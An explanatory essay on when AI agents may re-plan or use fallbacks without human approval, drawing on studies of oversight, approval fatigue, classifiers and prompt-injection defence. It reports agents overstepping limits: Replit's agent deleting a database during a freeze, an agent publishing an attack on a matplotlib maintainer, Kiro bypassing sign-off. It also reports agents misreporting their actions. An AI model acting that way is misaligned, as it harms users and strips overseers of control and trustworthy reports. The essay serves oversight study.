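# When may an AI agent switch to a fallback plan without asking a person?

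## What can an AI agent do when a step in its plan fails?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. There is no generally agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual features: some independence in planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model itself only produces text, so it needs tools to do things like read a file, query a database or place an order. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it gathers context, acts, checks the outcome and starts again until the task is complete.

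The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. IMDA distinguishes two ways that principals limit their agents. Permissions define the agent's "action-space", meaning which tools it may use and what it may do with them. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to use that space. An agent told to use its own judgement has much more autonomy than one given a detailed procedure. The distinction matters when a plan fails, because an agent with permission to place orders can often order from any supplier, but that permission alone does not determine whether it may switch suppliers.

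Developers usually divide long tasks among several agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, covers 338 works on coordinating several agents and describes this division as the dominant way the field has scaled up. An orchestrator agent splits the task, assigns the parts and tracks the whole, while sub-agents carry out the parts. Each part is a sub-goal with its own test of success. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a plan as an ordered sequence of subtasks. Each subtask has one agent, a set of capabilities that agent may use, an instruction, and any outputs it needs from earlier subtasks. Because subtasks rely on earlier outputs, a failure in one spreads to others.

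### An illustration: 40 laptops

The following purchase is invented. A company needs 40 laptops by a set date and gives the job to an orchestrator. The plan names supplier A, at 1,800,000 yen for the lot. It also names a fallback, supplier B, which the orchestrator may use only if A cannot deliver and the total stays at or below 2,000,000 yen. The company approved both before work began. (Sato (2026), in *The Agent Orchestration Protocol (AOP) for Agentic AI Systems*, a draft protocol, sketches a similar purchase of IT equipment, also with limits in yen.)

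Suppose the plan has five steps: confirm the quotation, place the order, receive the delivery, install the software, and hand out the machines. Each step depends on the one before it. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) represents such a plan as a graph, with arrows from each step to the steps that rely on it. When a step fails, the agent has to recheck it and every step that depends on it, directly or indirectly. If each of the *n* steps is equally likely to fail, the expected number to recheck is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *R* is the number of pairs of steps connected by a path of arrows. The five-step chain has ten such pairs, so the agent has to recheck three steps on average. If the order fails, it has to recheck four. If the five steps were independent, it would have to recheck only the one that failed.

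Tewari treats this count as a worst case. If supplier B sells the same model and can meet the same date, the failure affects only the order and the later steps stay the same, which is much of the appeal of a well-chosen fallback.

Before an agent can respond to a failed step, someone or something has to notice the failure. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) distinguishes detected failures, where the orchestrator observes a signal such as a timeout or an error message, from silent ones, where a step returns a wrong result and nothing flags it. For example, a cancellation notice from supplier A is a signal, but if an order form accepts "4" in place of "40" and returns a confirmation number, the failure stays silent at least until the delivery arrives.

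### The responses, from a second attempt to a call for help

Suresh Babu and Agrawal list eight recovery actions for an orchestrator, sorted by technique: retry, repair, substitute, replan, refresh, escalate, degrade and terminate. This section instead sorts the options by how far the agent moves from what its principal approved, which gives six.

The smallest response is a **retry**, in which the agent repeats the same step, perhaps after a pause. The agent decides this alone, and the approval of the step normally covers another attempt. Retries suit temporary faults, such as a server that is briefly down, but are of little use when the cause persists. *OrchestraBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude agent worked through a chain of arithmetic while the experimenters injected five kinds of failure. When a tool failed, the agent recovered every time by doing the calculation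 itself. In a version of the same test framed as a loan-approval process, it recovered 70% of the time. Where the source of an error was still present, retrying reproduced the error and delayed its detection. A retry can also do harm. If supplier A received the order and only the confirmation was lost, a second attempt buys 80 laptops.

Agents recover from many small errors by carrying on. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without outside help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. When an agent visibly recognised its error in the desktop tasks, it recovered within two more steps 73.3% of the time.

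A **pre-declared fallback** is an alternative that someone wrote down and the principal approved before work began, for use if a named step fails. Here the principal has already chosen between suppliers. The agent only has to check whether the activation condition holds, meaning that A really cannot deliver, and keep the total within the bound. This requires no inventiveness. Ordinary software has contained fixed branches like this for decades, although Suresh Babu and Agrawal point out that such workflows often don't explicitly diagnose what went wrong.

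In a **repair**, the agent keeps most of the old plan and writes a replacement for the part that failed. The principal has approved the goal and the original steps but has never seen the replacement. Repairs range from correcting the format of a date in an order form to finding a new supplier, C, on the internet and sending it the company's money. Engineers may use the same mechanism for both, but a purchasing manager would be unlikely to regard them as the same kind of decision.

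The agent can also write a **new plan**, which changes more than a repair does. In the systems that Mallick and colleagues describe, the new plan keeps the completed subtasks and their outputs but replaces everything still pending with a new sequence, which may be of any length and use any agents and capabilities. Tewari cites a benchmark of travel-planning agents by Yuan and colleagues in which replanning changed six to nine slots of an itinerary and repair changed one or two. The agent, or the model that does its planning, decides what goes into the new plan, so the principal's earlier approval covers only the goal, the permissions and any general limits that came with them.

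**Abandonment** means the agent gives up all or part of the goal. It includes what Suresh Babu and Agrawal call "degrade", since an agent that delivers 30 of 40 laptops and reports the shortfall has abandoned a quarter of the task. Principals seldom approve abandonment in advance. Abandoning the whole order may leave 40 people without a computer when the deadline passes, even though it can look like the cautious choice because the agent does nothing further.

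In the last option, **escalation**, the agent passes the decision to someone with more authority, ultimately a person, and waits for the answer. Escalating does not itself change any step, and any of the other five responses may follow. The person can take the failure into account, which the company could not do when it approved the plan, but deciding takes time and attention. Tewari groups escalation with abandonment as outside options that the agent takes when neither a repair nor a new plan is worthwhile. Questions of authority require separating the two, because an agent that abandons the purchase has made a decision that escalation would leave open.

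How often an agent escalates to a person depends on how people oversee it. IMDA sets out four arrangements. In the strictest, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at each significant step. In the third, it needs approval only when something fails or at a critical step, such as a payment above a preset amount. In the loosest, a person only observes and may audit the record afterwards.

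Choosing the best response to a failure is a technical problem that depends on how extensive the damage is and what resources each remedy would use. Who may make that choice is a separate problem, because an agent that can identify the best repair may still lack the authority to carry it out.

### What orchestrators do at present

Most current designs let the agent choose what to do when a step fails. Tewari writes that deployed systems follow conventions, such as retrying a fixed number of times or making a new plan after every disturbance. Mallick and colleagues observe that the orchestrators they survey, which re-plan after failures, aim to finish the task, and none of these systems enforces constraints on the agents' behaviour.

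*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) describes how an agent that works on websites can respond to a failed step without involving a person. After each sub-goal, a language model acting as judge assesses whether the intended effect has occurred. Depending on the result, the agent moves on to the next sub-goal, retries the current one or re-plans. When it re-plans, the agent's own model first decides whether the old plan is salvageable, then either continues from the current state or writes a new plan from scratch.

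Commercial toolkits work similarly. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a ready-made orchestrator called Magentic, in which a manager agent records in a ledger after each round whether the team is making progress. Rounds without progress add to a stall counter, and once the counter passes its limit, the manager resets and re-plans automatically. The sample code allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the stable release, describes these numbers as the guardrails and adds that "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager’s call." The numbers limit how long the manager may keep trying, but not how much the next plan may differ from the last.

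The same product has a setting for human review. When it is on, a person sees each proposed plan, including any made after a stall, and approves it or asks for changes. The setting is off by default in the Python version of the toolkit and on by default in the .NET version. So if two companies build the same purchasing agent, one in Python and the other in .NET, and neither changes the setting, a person will review the new plan only at the company using .NET.

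Smaller systems show the same pattern. *AnovaX* (2026) presents a voice assistant that operates a computer and whose recovery layer is designed to reach the goal "without another round-trip to the user". When a core step fails, for example because an application is missing, a language model writes new steps for up to six turns, using at most twenty helper agents in total. The new steps go through the same safety check as the original ones. The check can block a forbidden action, but it doesn't test whether the user would have wanted the substitute.

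Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a different arrangement, in an experimental feature that is off by default. A lead agent assigns tasks to other agents, called teammates, and a task stays blocked until the tasks it depends on are complete. If a teammate has to plan before it starts, the software approves the plan automatically, without the lead agent examining it. The usual permission prompts still apply when the teammate wants to edit a file or run a command, and they appear in the lead's session, so the user is asked about individual actions but not about the plan. Anthropic also warns that teammates may stop after an error instead of recovering. The user then gives them further instructions or starts a replacement.

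### Supplier A cancels

Now supplier A cancels the laptop order. The orchestrator has a tool for placing orders and enough money to pay for them, so it is technically able to do any of the following. The prices and extra options are again invented.

| Next move | Type of response | What the company approved beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ask A to reinstate the order at the same price | Retry | The supplier, the price and the order |
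| Order 40 laptops from B for 1,950,000 yen | Pre-declared fallback | B, up to 2,000,000 yen, if A cannot deliver |
| Order 40 laptops from C for 1,900,000 yen | Repair | The quantity and the date, but not C |
| Lease 40 laptops for a year | New plan | The need for 40 laptops by the date |
| Buy 30 laptops and report the shortfall | Partial abandonment | Nothing |
| Put the choice to the purchasing manager | Escalation | Nothing, and it needs no prior approval |

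Supplier C would cost less than supplier B and might be the better buy, but the company has approved only B. Even ordering from B takes judgement, because a supplier that cancels today may be able to deliver next week or at a higher price. Which of these choices may the orchestrator make without asking a person?

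## Why would unlimited re-planning defeat human oversight?

The simplest rule would let the orchestrator make any of these moves, so long as 40 laptops arrive on time. Sato rejects that rule in the Agent Orchestration Protocol, arguing that someone must grant the authority to re-plan explicitly, with bounds and an audit trail. The draft continues: "Unlimited autonomous re-planning is ungoverned orchestration under a different name." It is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and Sato's text has no formal standing there. The sentence is therefore only as strong as the reasoning behind it, which the draft gives in a few lines. Applied to the laptop purchase, the argument goes roughly like this:

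1. The company approves a plan, including the suppliers and the prices.
2. The orchestrator may replace any remaining step whenever it judges that a step has failed, as often as it likes. The approved steps therefore no longer bind it. Only the goal does, along with whatever its tools can't do.
3. Many courses of action reach the goal, and the company would refuse some of them. The orchestrator could buy refurbished machines, pay an unknown seller in advance or sign a three-year lease.
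4. A reviewer finds an order to supplier C in the log. The orchestrator may have misread the plan, ignored it or replaced it, and the log entry would look the same in each case. Because the orchestrator may always replace the plan, the reviewer can't call the order a deviation.
5. Oversight now has no standard to compare against. The company's approval covered steps that may never happen. Someone monitoring the purchase has no way to know when to step in, and an auditor can establish only that the orchestrator did what it last decided to do.

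Sato's draft makes the same point about agents that start work without declaring what they intend: "deviation cannot be distinguished from intention". It proposes that a separate enforcement component, not the orchestrator, hold the plan. This component checks each proposed change against policy and saves the result as a new version, and an auditor can later compare the plan with a record of what the agents did. If the orchestrator merely logged every plan it wrote, the auditor could check its actions against its latest plan, but couldn't check that plan against anything the company had agreed to.

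The argument depends heavily on re-planning being unlimited. It applies where the only limits are on rounds and resets, as in Microsoft's sample code, but not to an agent that may change certain steps within bounds. Sato's draft, for example, lets some orchestrators write their own new sub-goals as long as these stay inside the original mandate.

The argument is also slightly overstated. A reviewer with no plan to check against would still recognise theft or fraud, but could not spot ordinary departures, such as the wrong supplier or an unwanted lease, which account for most purchasing mistakes.

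### How often do agents leave the approved plan?

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They developed a list of 23 kinds of failure from a sample of the posts, then used a language model to classify the whole collection. The model identified 6,623 instances of failure across 4,367 posts.

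In 763 instances (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan it had agreed on with the user. Mittal and colleagues call this execution deviation. They paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." In another 863 instances (13.0%), the agent violated an explicit instruction. It strayed outside the task in 498 instances, and in 276 it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking.

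These counts of complaints don't measure how often agents deviate, because people tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures they had met most often bore no relation to the ranking on Reddit. The categories also don't separate deviations that followed a failed step from those that didn't, so an unknown share of the 763 involved re-planning in response to a failure.

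The group of failures that includes execution deviation and instruction violation fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of reports over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. But this share also falls when other complaints grow, and complaints about wasted resources and about agents that stop too early or keep running without making progress did grow.

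A user can report an execution deviation only if they expected the agent to follow a particular course. Someone who had told the agent to change the plan whenever it saw fit would have had little to report, even if the agent had done exactly the same things. The survey also suggests that such users would miss some of the worst cases. Participants rated each kind of failure for severity and for how easy it would be to notice, and they tended to rate the more severe failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Consequential action without permission was among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice.

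Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two databases with 3,754 records in total and kept 695 publicly documented incidents in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 overlapping kinds of failure and coded each for autonomy. A person took part in each contribution the agent made in 453 incidents, and the agent took the lead in the other 242.

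The largest category was boundary violation, with 261 incidents in which the agent reached further or did more than its user understood they had delegated. In 81 incidents, people could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. In 60, they could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. In another 42, the people affected had no effective way to undo or correct the damage.

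Wang and colleagues warn that the numbers reflect what the public record contains, and they draw no conclusions from the differences between them. Incident reports also rarely record what approvals an agent needed, so nobody can say how many of the 261 boundary violations broke an approved plan. Their main finding is that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, and that whoever deploys the agent sets that interval. An agent that never has to bring a changed plan back to a person can extend the interval to the whole task.

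### Replit's agent deletes a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

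A freeze was in force, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. SaaStr had repeated this instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. After its database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands when Lemkin questioned it.

The agent encountered what looked like a failed step and took a new one that nobody had approved. Nobody had given it unlimited authority to re-plan, and its order to do nothing was unusually clear, so Lemkin could recognise the deletion as a violation as soon as he learned of it. The order did not block the deletion, and SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze was impossible on Replit's platform.

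According to SaaStr, though, the biggest problem was that development work and live data shared a single database, which the agent could access directly. Within days, Replit announced that it would separate the two and restrict the agent to the development copy by default. SaaStr believes this separation would have prevented the deletion, which makes the incident mainly a failure of permissions. A carefully approved plan would probably not have helped, since the agent would have received it in the same form as the freeze. Wang and colleagues, who include this incident in their collection, argue that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition works only as a request.

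### A coding agent attacks a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recorded the events on 12 February 2026. An account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of posts about the affair, quotes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and propose the fixes to the projects. The operator had also told it to blog frequently about its work. When it reported that someone had commented on a proposal, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor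 read it before it went online. The file defining the agent's personality contained instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and declared everything else "fair game".

This case is close to unlimited re-planning. The agent had a goal and a set of tools. When Shambaugh rejected its code, one of its steps failed, and it was free to choose what to do next. It was allowed to publish posts because the operator had asked for a blog. It ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. Tighter permissions could also have helped, such as holding every post until a person had read it. But the operator had no approved plan to compare the post with and, apart from the vague rule about obnoxiousness, no limit that the agent had clearly crossed. After the complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional"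 and left it running, and it was still active six days after the attack.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. If the operator did direct it, the incident is a case of a person misusing an agent and has little to do with re-planning.

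In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations while working on an assigned task. AISI's *Incident Report* found no real-world harm from these actions.

### Would tight permissions and an undo button be enough?

If better permissions would have saved Lemkin's database, perhaps people don't need to approve an agent's plan. A company could restrict the agent to actions that do no lasting damage and let it re-plan without limit.

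Two other incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection support this. A coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and all its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data, and a narrower one would have stopped it whatever its plan. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This was a poor plan, but the agent could carry it out only because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that such changes normally required.

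So the objection holds for work where every permitted action stays in a contained space and someone can undo it. An agent editing a copy of a program that a person will review before use can change its plan twenty times without much harm, so requiring approval for each change would add little.

The argument for relying on permissions is less convincing once an agent has to spend money, publish things or deal with outsiders. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. A shopping agent needs some means of payment, but permission to use it doesn't determine whether the agent should buy at a given moment. The laptop orchestrator has the same problem unless the company restricts payments to named suppliers. The company could also allow payments to B only after A cancels, and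 only up to 2,000,000 yen, but the permissions would then contain the approved plan and its fallback in another format. There is also a formal proof that checking permissions one step at a time is insufficient, which is relevant to the question of how far a new plan may depart from the old one.

Undoing an action can be hard, because it depends on what the action left intact. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. The attack on Shambaugh was also hard to reverse, because taking the post down would not change the minds of readers who had already sided with the agent. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

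People also need to know that they can undo an action. Replit's agent told Lemkin it had destroyed every version of the database. He seems to have believed this, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback function that covered database changes. SaaStr eventually recovered its data.

### What if the agent's plan is better?

In the laptop example, supplier C charges 50,000 yen less than supplier B. The orchestrator also has the information that A has cancelled, which the company did not have when it approved the plan. As agents become more capable, their new plans should more often improve on the old ones, and it seems perverse to make a good planner follow an outdated plan.

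Sticking to a plan for too long is also a recognised failure. Mittal and colleagues found 35 reports of agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed, and they note that aviation researchers call the equivalent mistake by pilots "plan continuation error". Neither this small count nor the 763 reports of deviation shows how common these behaviours are.

But the argument against unlimited re-planning never assumed that the new plan would be worse. The company may have reasons to avoid supplier C that it never wrote down, such as an old dispute over an invoice. Shambaugh had a reason of this sort for closing the agent's proposal. Besides the project's rule that a human must be involved in new contributions, he had set the task aside so that beginners could learn from it, and describing it had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. An agent that judged the situation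 by the quality of its code would see only that a maintainer had refused a useful improvement. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having anyway.)

Even if an agent's choices almost always matched its principal's, the principal would want evidence of that before relying on the agent. The obvious way to get it is to compare the agent's choices with what the principal approved over many tasks. An agent with unlimited authority from the start produces no such record, because nobody states in advance what they would have approved.

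This objection is still a valid argument against rigid plans. It supports setting wide bounds, which the principal can widen further as an agent's record improves, and letting the agent propose something better than the approved fallback. Waiting for an answer to that proposal may sometimes cost more than the 50,000 yen at stake, but none of this requires letting the agent adopt whatever plan it prefers.

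### Could people just judge the results?

Companies often hire contractors without asking how they will do the work, then inspect the result and decide whether to pay. If 40 working laptops arrive on time at an acceptable price, the purchasing manager may not care how the orchestrator got them.

This is sensible when a person can easily inspect the result, a mistake does little harm and the agent's actions affect nothing else. In those cases, requiring an approved plan adds little. The laptop purchase meets only the first condition. The manager can count the machines, but won't learn from the count that the orchestrator sent employees' names and home addresses to a leasing company. If the machines are wrong, the money has already been spent.

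Users also care about more than the result. Mittal and colleagues cite a study of "delegation regret" by Pochampally and colleagues. It found that users often regretted delegating a task when the agent overstepped the authority they had meant to give it, even if they rated the final output as successful.

People often learn the result from the agent itself. In 679 of the instances that Mittal and colleagues collected (10.3%), an agent misreported the actions it had taken. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. Wang and colleagues found 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Someone who judges only by results needs to check them using a source other than the agent before anything else depends on the work.

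## Why not ask a person every time?

The opposite rule would make the orchestrator stop at every failed step and ask the purchasing manager to choose. The manager has the authority to pick supplier C, may remember the old dispute over the invoice, and would know when choosing that A has cancelled. If the manager answered at once and read every request carefully, the company would have little reason to let the orchestrator change anything by itself. In practice, people answer late, and they read less carefully the more often an agent asks.

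### Delay and volume

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The reviews span about seven months and come from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period, and found that the median wait between proposal and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They suspect that reviewers had built up a backlog, although the agents may also have started submitting at different times of day.

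These reviewers were judging finished work, and a purchasing manager might well respond faster. But even a delay of a few hours matters if supplier B's quotation expires that evening, and robotaxis have stopped in traffic while waiting for a person to confirm their next move.

The number of requests is also a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents that work with files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk and turned off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

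### Approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of the company's programming agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates prove little by themselves, since most of the commands were probably safe.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a second AI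 model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the 13.6% is probably too low for people protecting something they care about. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which might explain some of the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify making the classifier the default in its product. Even so, the figure would have to be much higher for these testers to be a dependable safeguard.

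The GitHub reviewers changed in the same direction over months. They approved 27.9% of the agents' proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while writing 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same repositories, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and all the main agents received updates during the period. If the agents improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. This is some evidence of habit, but people who trust an agent for good reasons would also comment less.

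*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It contrasts a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. In the second, the reviewer can miss a malicious action among the routine ones. These results come from modelling, not from an experiment with people, but the reasoning fits Anthropic's data. Each request about a harmless step leaves the reviewer less attention for a harmful one.

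Some of the damage is avoidable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and watching for two signs: reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and review times that don't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only be tired. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If the purchasing manager refuses an order from supplier C, the reason could be C, the price, or the use of any supplier the company doesn't know. An orchestrator that learns only that this order failed will soon propose supplier D, which may be open to the same objection.

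Experienced users seem to stop approving each step. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own users, reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. According to The Decoder's news report on the same study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code also stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. Stepping in works for code that someone can revert, but not for a laptop order that the orchestrator has already placed.

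### What is a good intervention worth?

An attentive overseer might rescue a failing task or break one that was going well. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured both effects, using AI models as the overseers. Agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before each irreversible action, the overseer saw the run so far and either allowed the action or replaced it. It could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end.

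Canale and Soulis then restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention. They let the agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from its own original action. Subtracting the second success rate from the first gives the effect of the intervention, excluding recoveries the agent would have made anyway.

Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure. On these, one intervention raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the overseer. Each of the five overseers also intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that were heading for success, but did almost no harm, with an average effect of 0 to +0.8 points.

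This is encouraging, but the design somewhat favours the overseers. Canale and Soulis kept only successful runs that also succeeded in at least 80% of replays, which are presumably harder to break than ordinary runs. In another part of the study, models read a complete failed run and proposed one correction. One model changed the amount of a refund, and the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five replays of its original action.

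The study also doesn't show how well people would do. A run contained 17 checkpoints on average, and the models could easily reread the history at each one. A person in the same role would have to look through many harmless actions to find the one worth changing, which is much like the task that Anthropic's testers failed. Being good at explaining failures also doesn't guarantee being able to prevent them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it corrected failed runs afterwards, but by only 31 points when it oversaw the same runs live. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between the two.

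### Needing a person less often

If interventions are valuable but people's attention is scarce, the agent should ask only when a person is likely to add something. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose two measures of how often an agent needs a person. "HITL load" ("human in the loop") is the total number of human interventions across the tasks the agent completes. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks it completes with at most *k* interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes alone.

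Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is designed to resist instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks which data could have influenced each decision. A consequential action needs a person's approval only if it breaks a rule about these labels, such as when an untrusted email influenced the decision. PRUDENTIA also has access to the rules while it plans, so it can look for a plan that needs no approval.

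Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Using o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without a person, while a basic agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%. PRUDENTIA also needed less human intervention, by a factor of up to 2.9.

The agent can ask less often partly because it can ask a person to endorse a source instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, a person can approve the ten actions separately, or read the email once and endorse it as trustworthy, after which the agent carries out the whole list. But someone who endorses a malicious email authorises ten bad actions with one click. Kolluri and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people would judge these requests correctly.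 Their rules also guard only against hidden instructions, so an agent that completes a task without asking may still have misunderstood it.

Another approach is to let an automated classifier decide most requests. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Claude Code also goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. But in an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17%. In these misses, it had usually recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said, such as taking a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic still recommends careful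 human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Deciding beforehand

A person can also make the decision before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that this is itself a form of oversight. The principal writes what they call a normative agenda, which states the task's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand control back to a person. Afterwards the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

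Their account fits the fallback in the laptop purchase well. When the company approved supplier B, it thought about the price, the supplier and the circumstances in which it would want to switch. If A cancels and the orchestrator orders from B, the orchestrator is acting on that judgement, which the company made earlier than it would have under a rule of asking every time.

People may consider a fallback more carefully when they approve it as part of a plan than when the agent asks about it mid-task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans, though it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since some of the rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind about what they want. A fallback included in the plan gets some of that attention, whereas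 the same choice mid-task is just another permission request.

There is also evidence against approving actions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, and a second relied on automated review. The third set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

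The group with standing rules did worst. Its block rate for excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action. The rules group let through 148 excessive actions, about 60% of those it faced. Only 15 of these ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision.

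This is a reason to be cautious about advance approval, though perhaps a weaker one for fallbacks. "Spend money" is too broad a category for "always" or "never" to be a sensible answer. A person can much more easily accept or refuse "Buy from B for up to 2,000,000 yen if A cannot deliver." Yan did not test rules that narrow, so we don't yet know whether people would commit to them and choose them well.

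### What if nobody foresaw the circumstances?

Suppose the company approves the fallback on Monday, customers of supplier B report on Wednesday that it has stopped delivering, and A cancels on Thursday. The activation condition holds and the price is within the bound, but nobody at the company would now choose B. When the company approved the fallback, it imagined a situation in which B was still delivering.

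Baum and colleagues accept that no principal can list every relevant circumstance. In one of their examples, an AI secretary may decline unsolicited media requests. The permission seems harmless until the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. They say that a fuller rule could not have prevented every such exception. They therefore ask for an explicit specification that the principal can revise, but it need not be complete. The conditions for handing control back are meant to cover many of the cases it misses. The company could tell the orchestrator to check B's recent record and ask if anything has changed, or let the approval expire after a week.

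This helps, but someone still has to decide in advance what counts as a relevant change, and the orchestrator has to recognise one when it happens.

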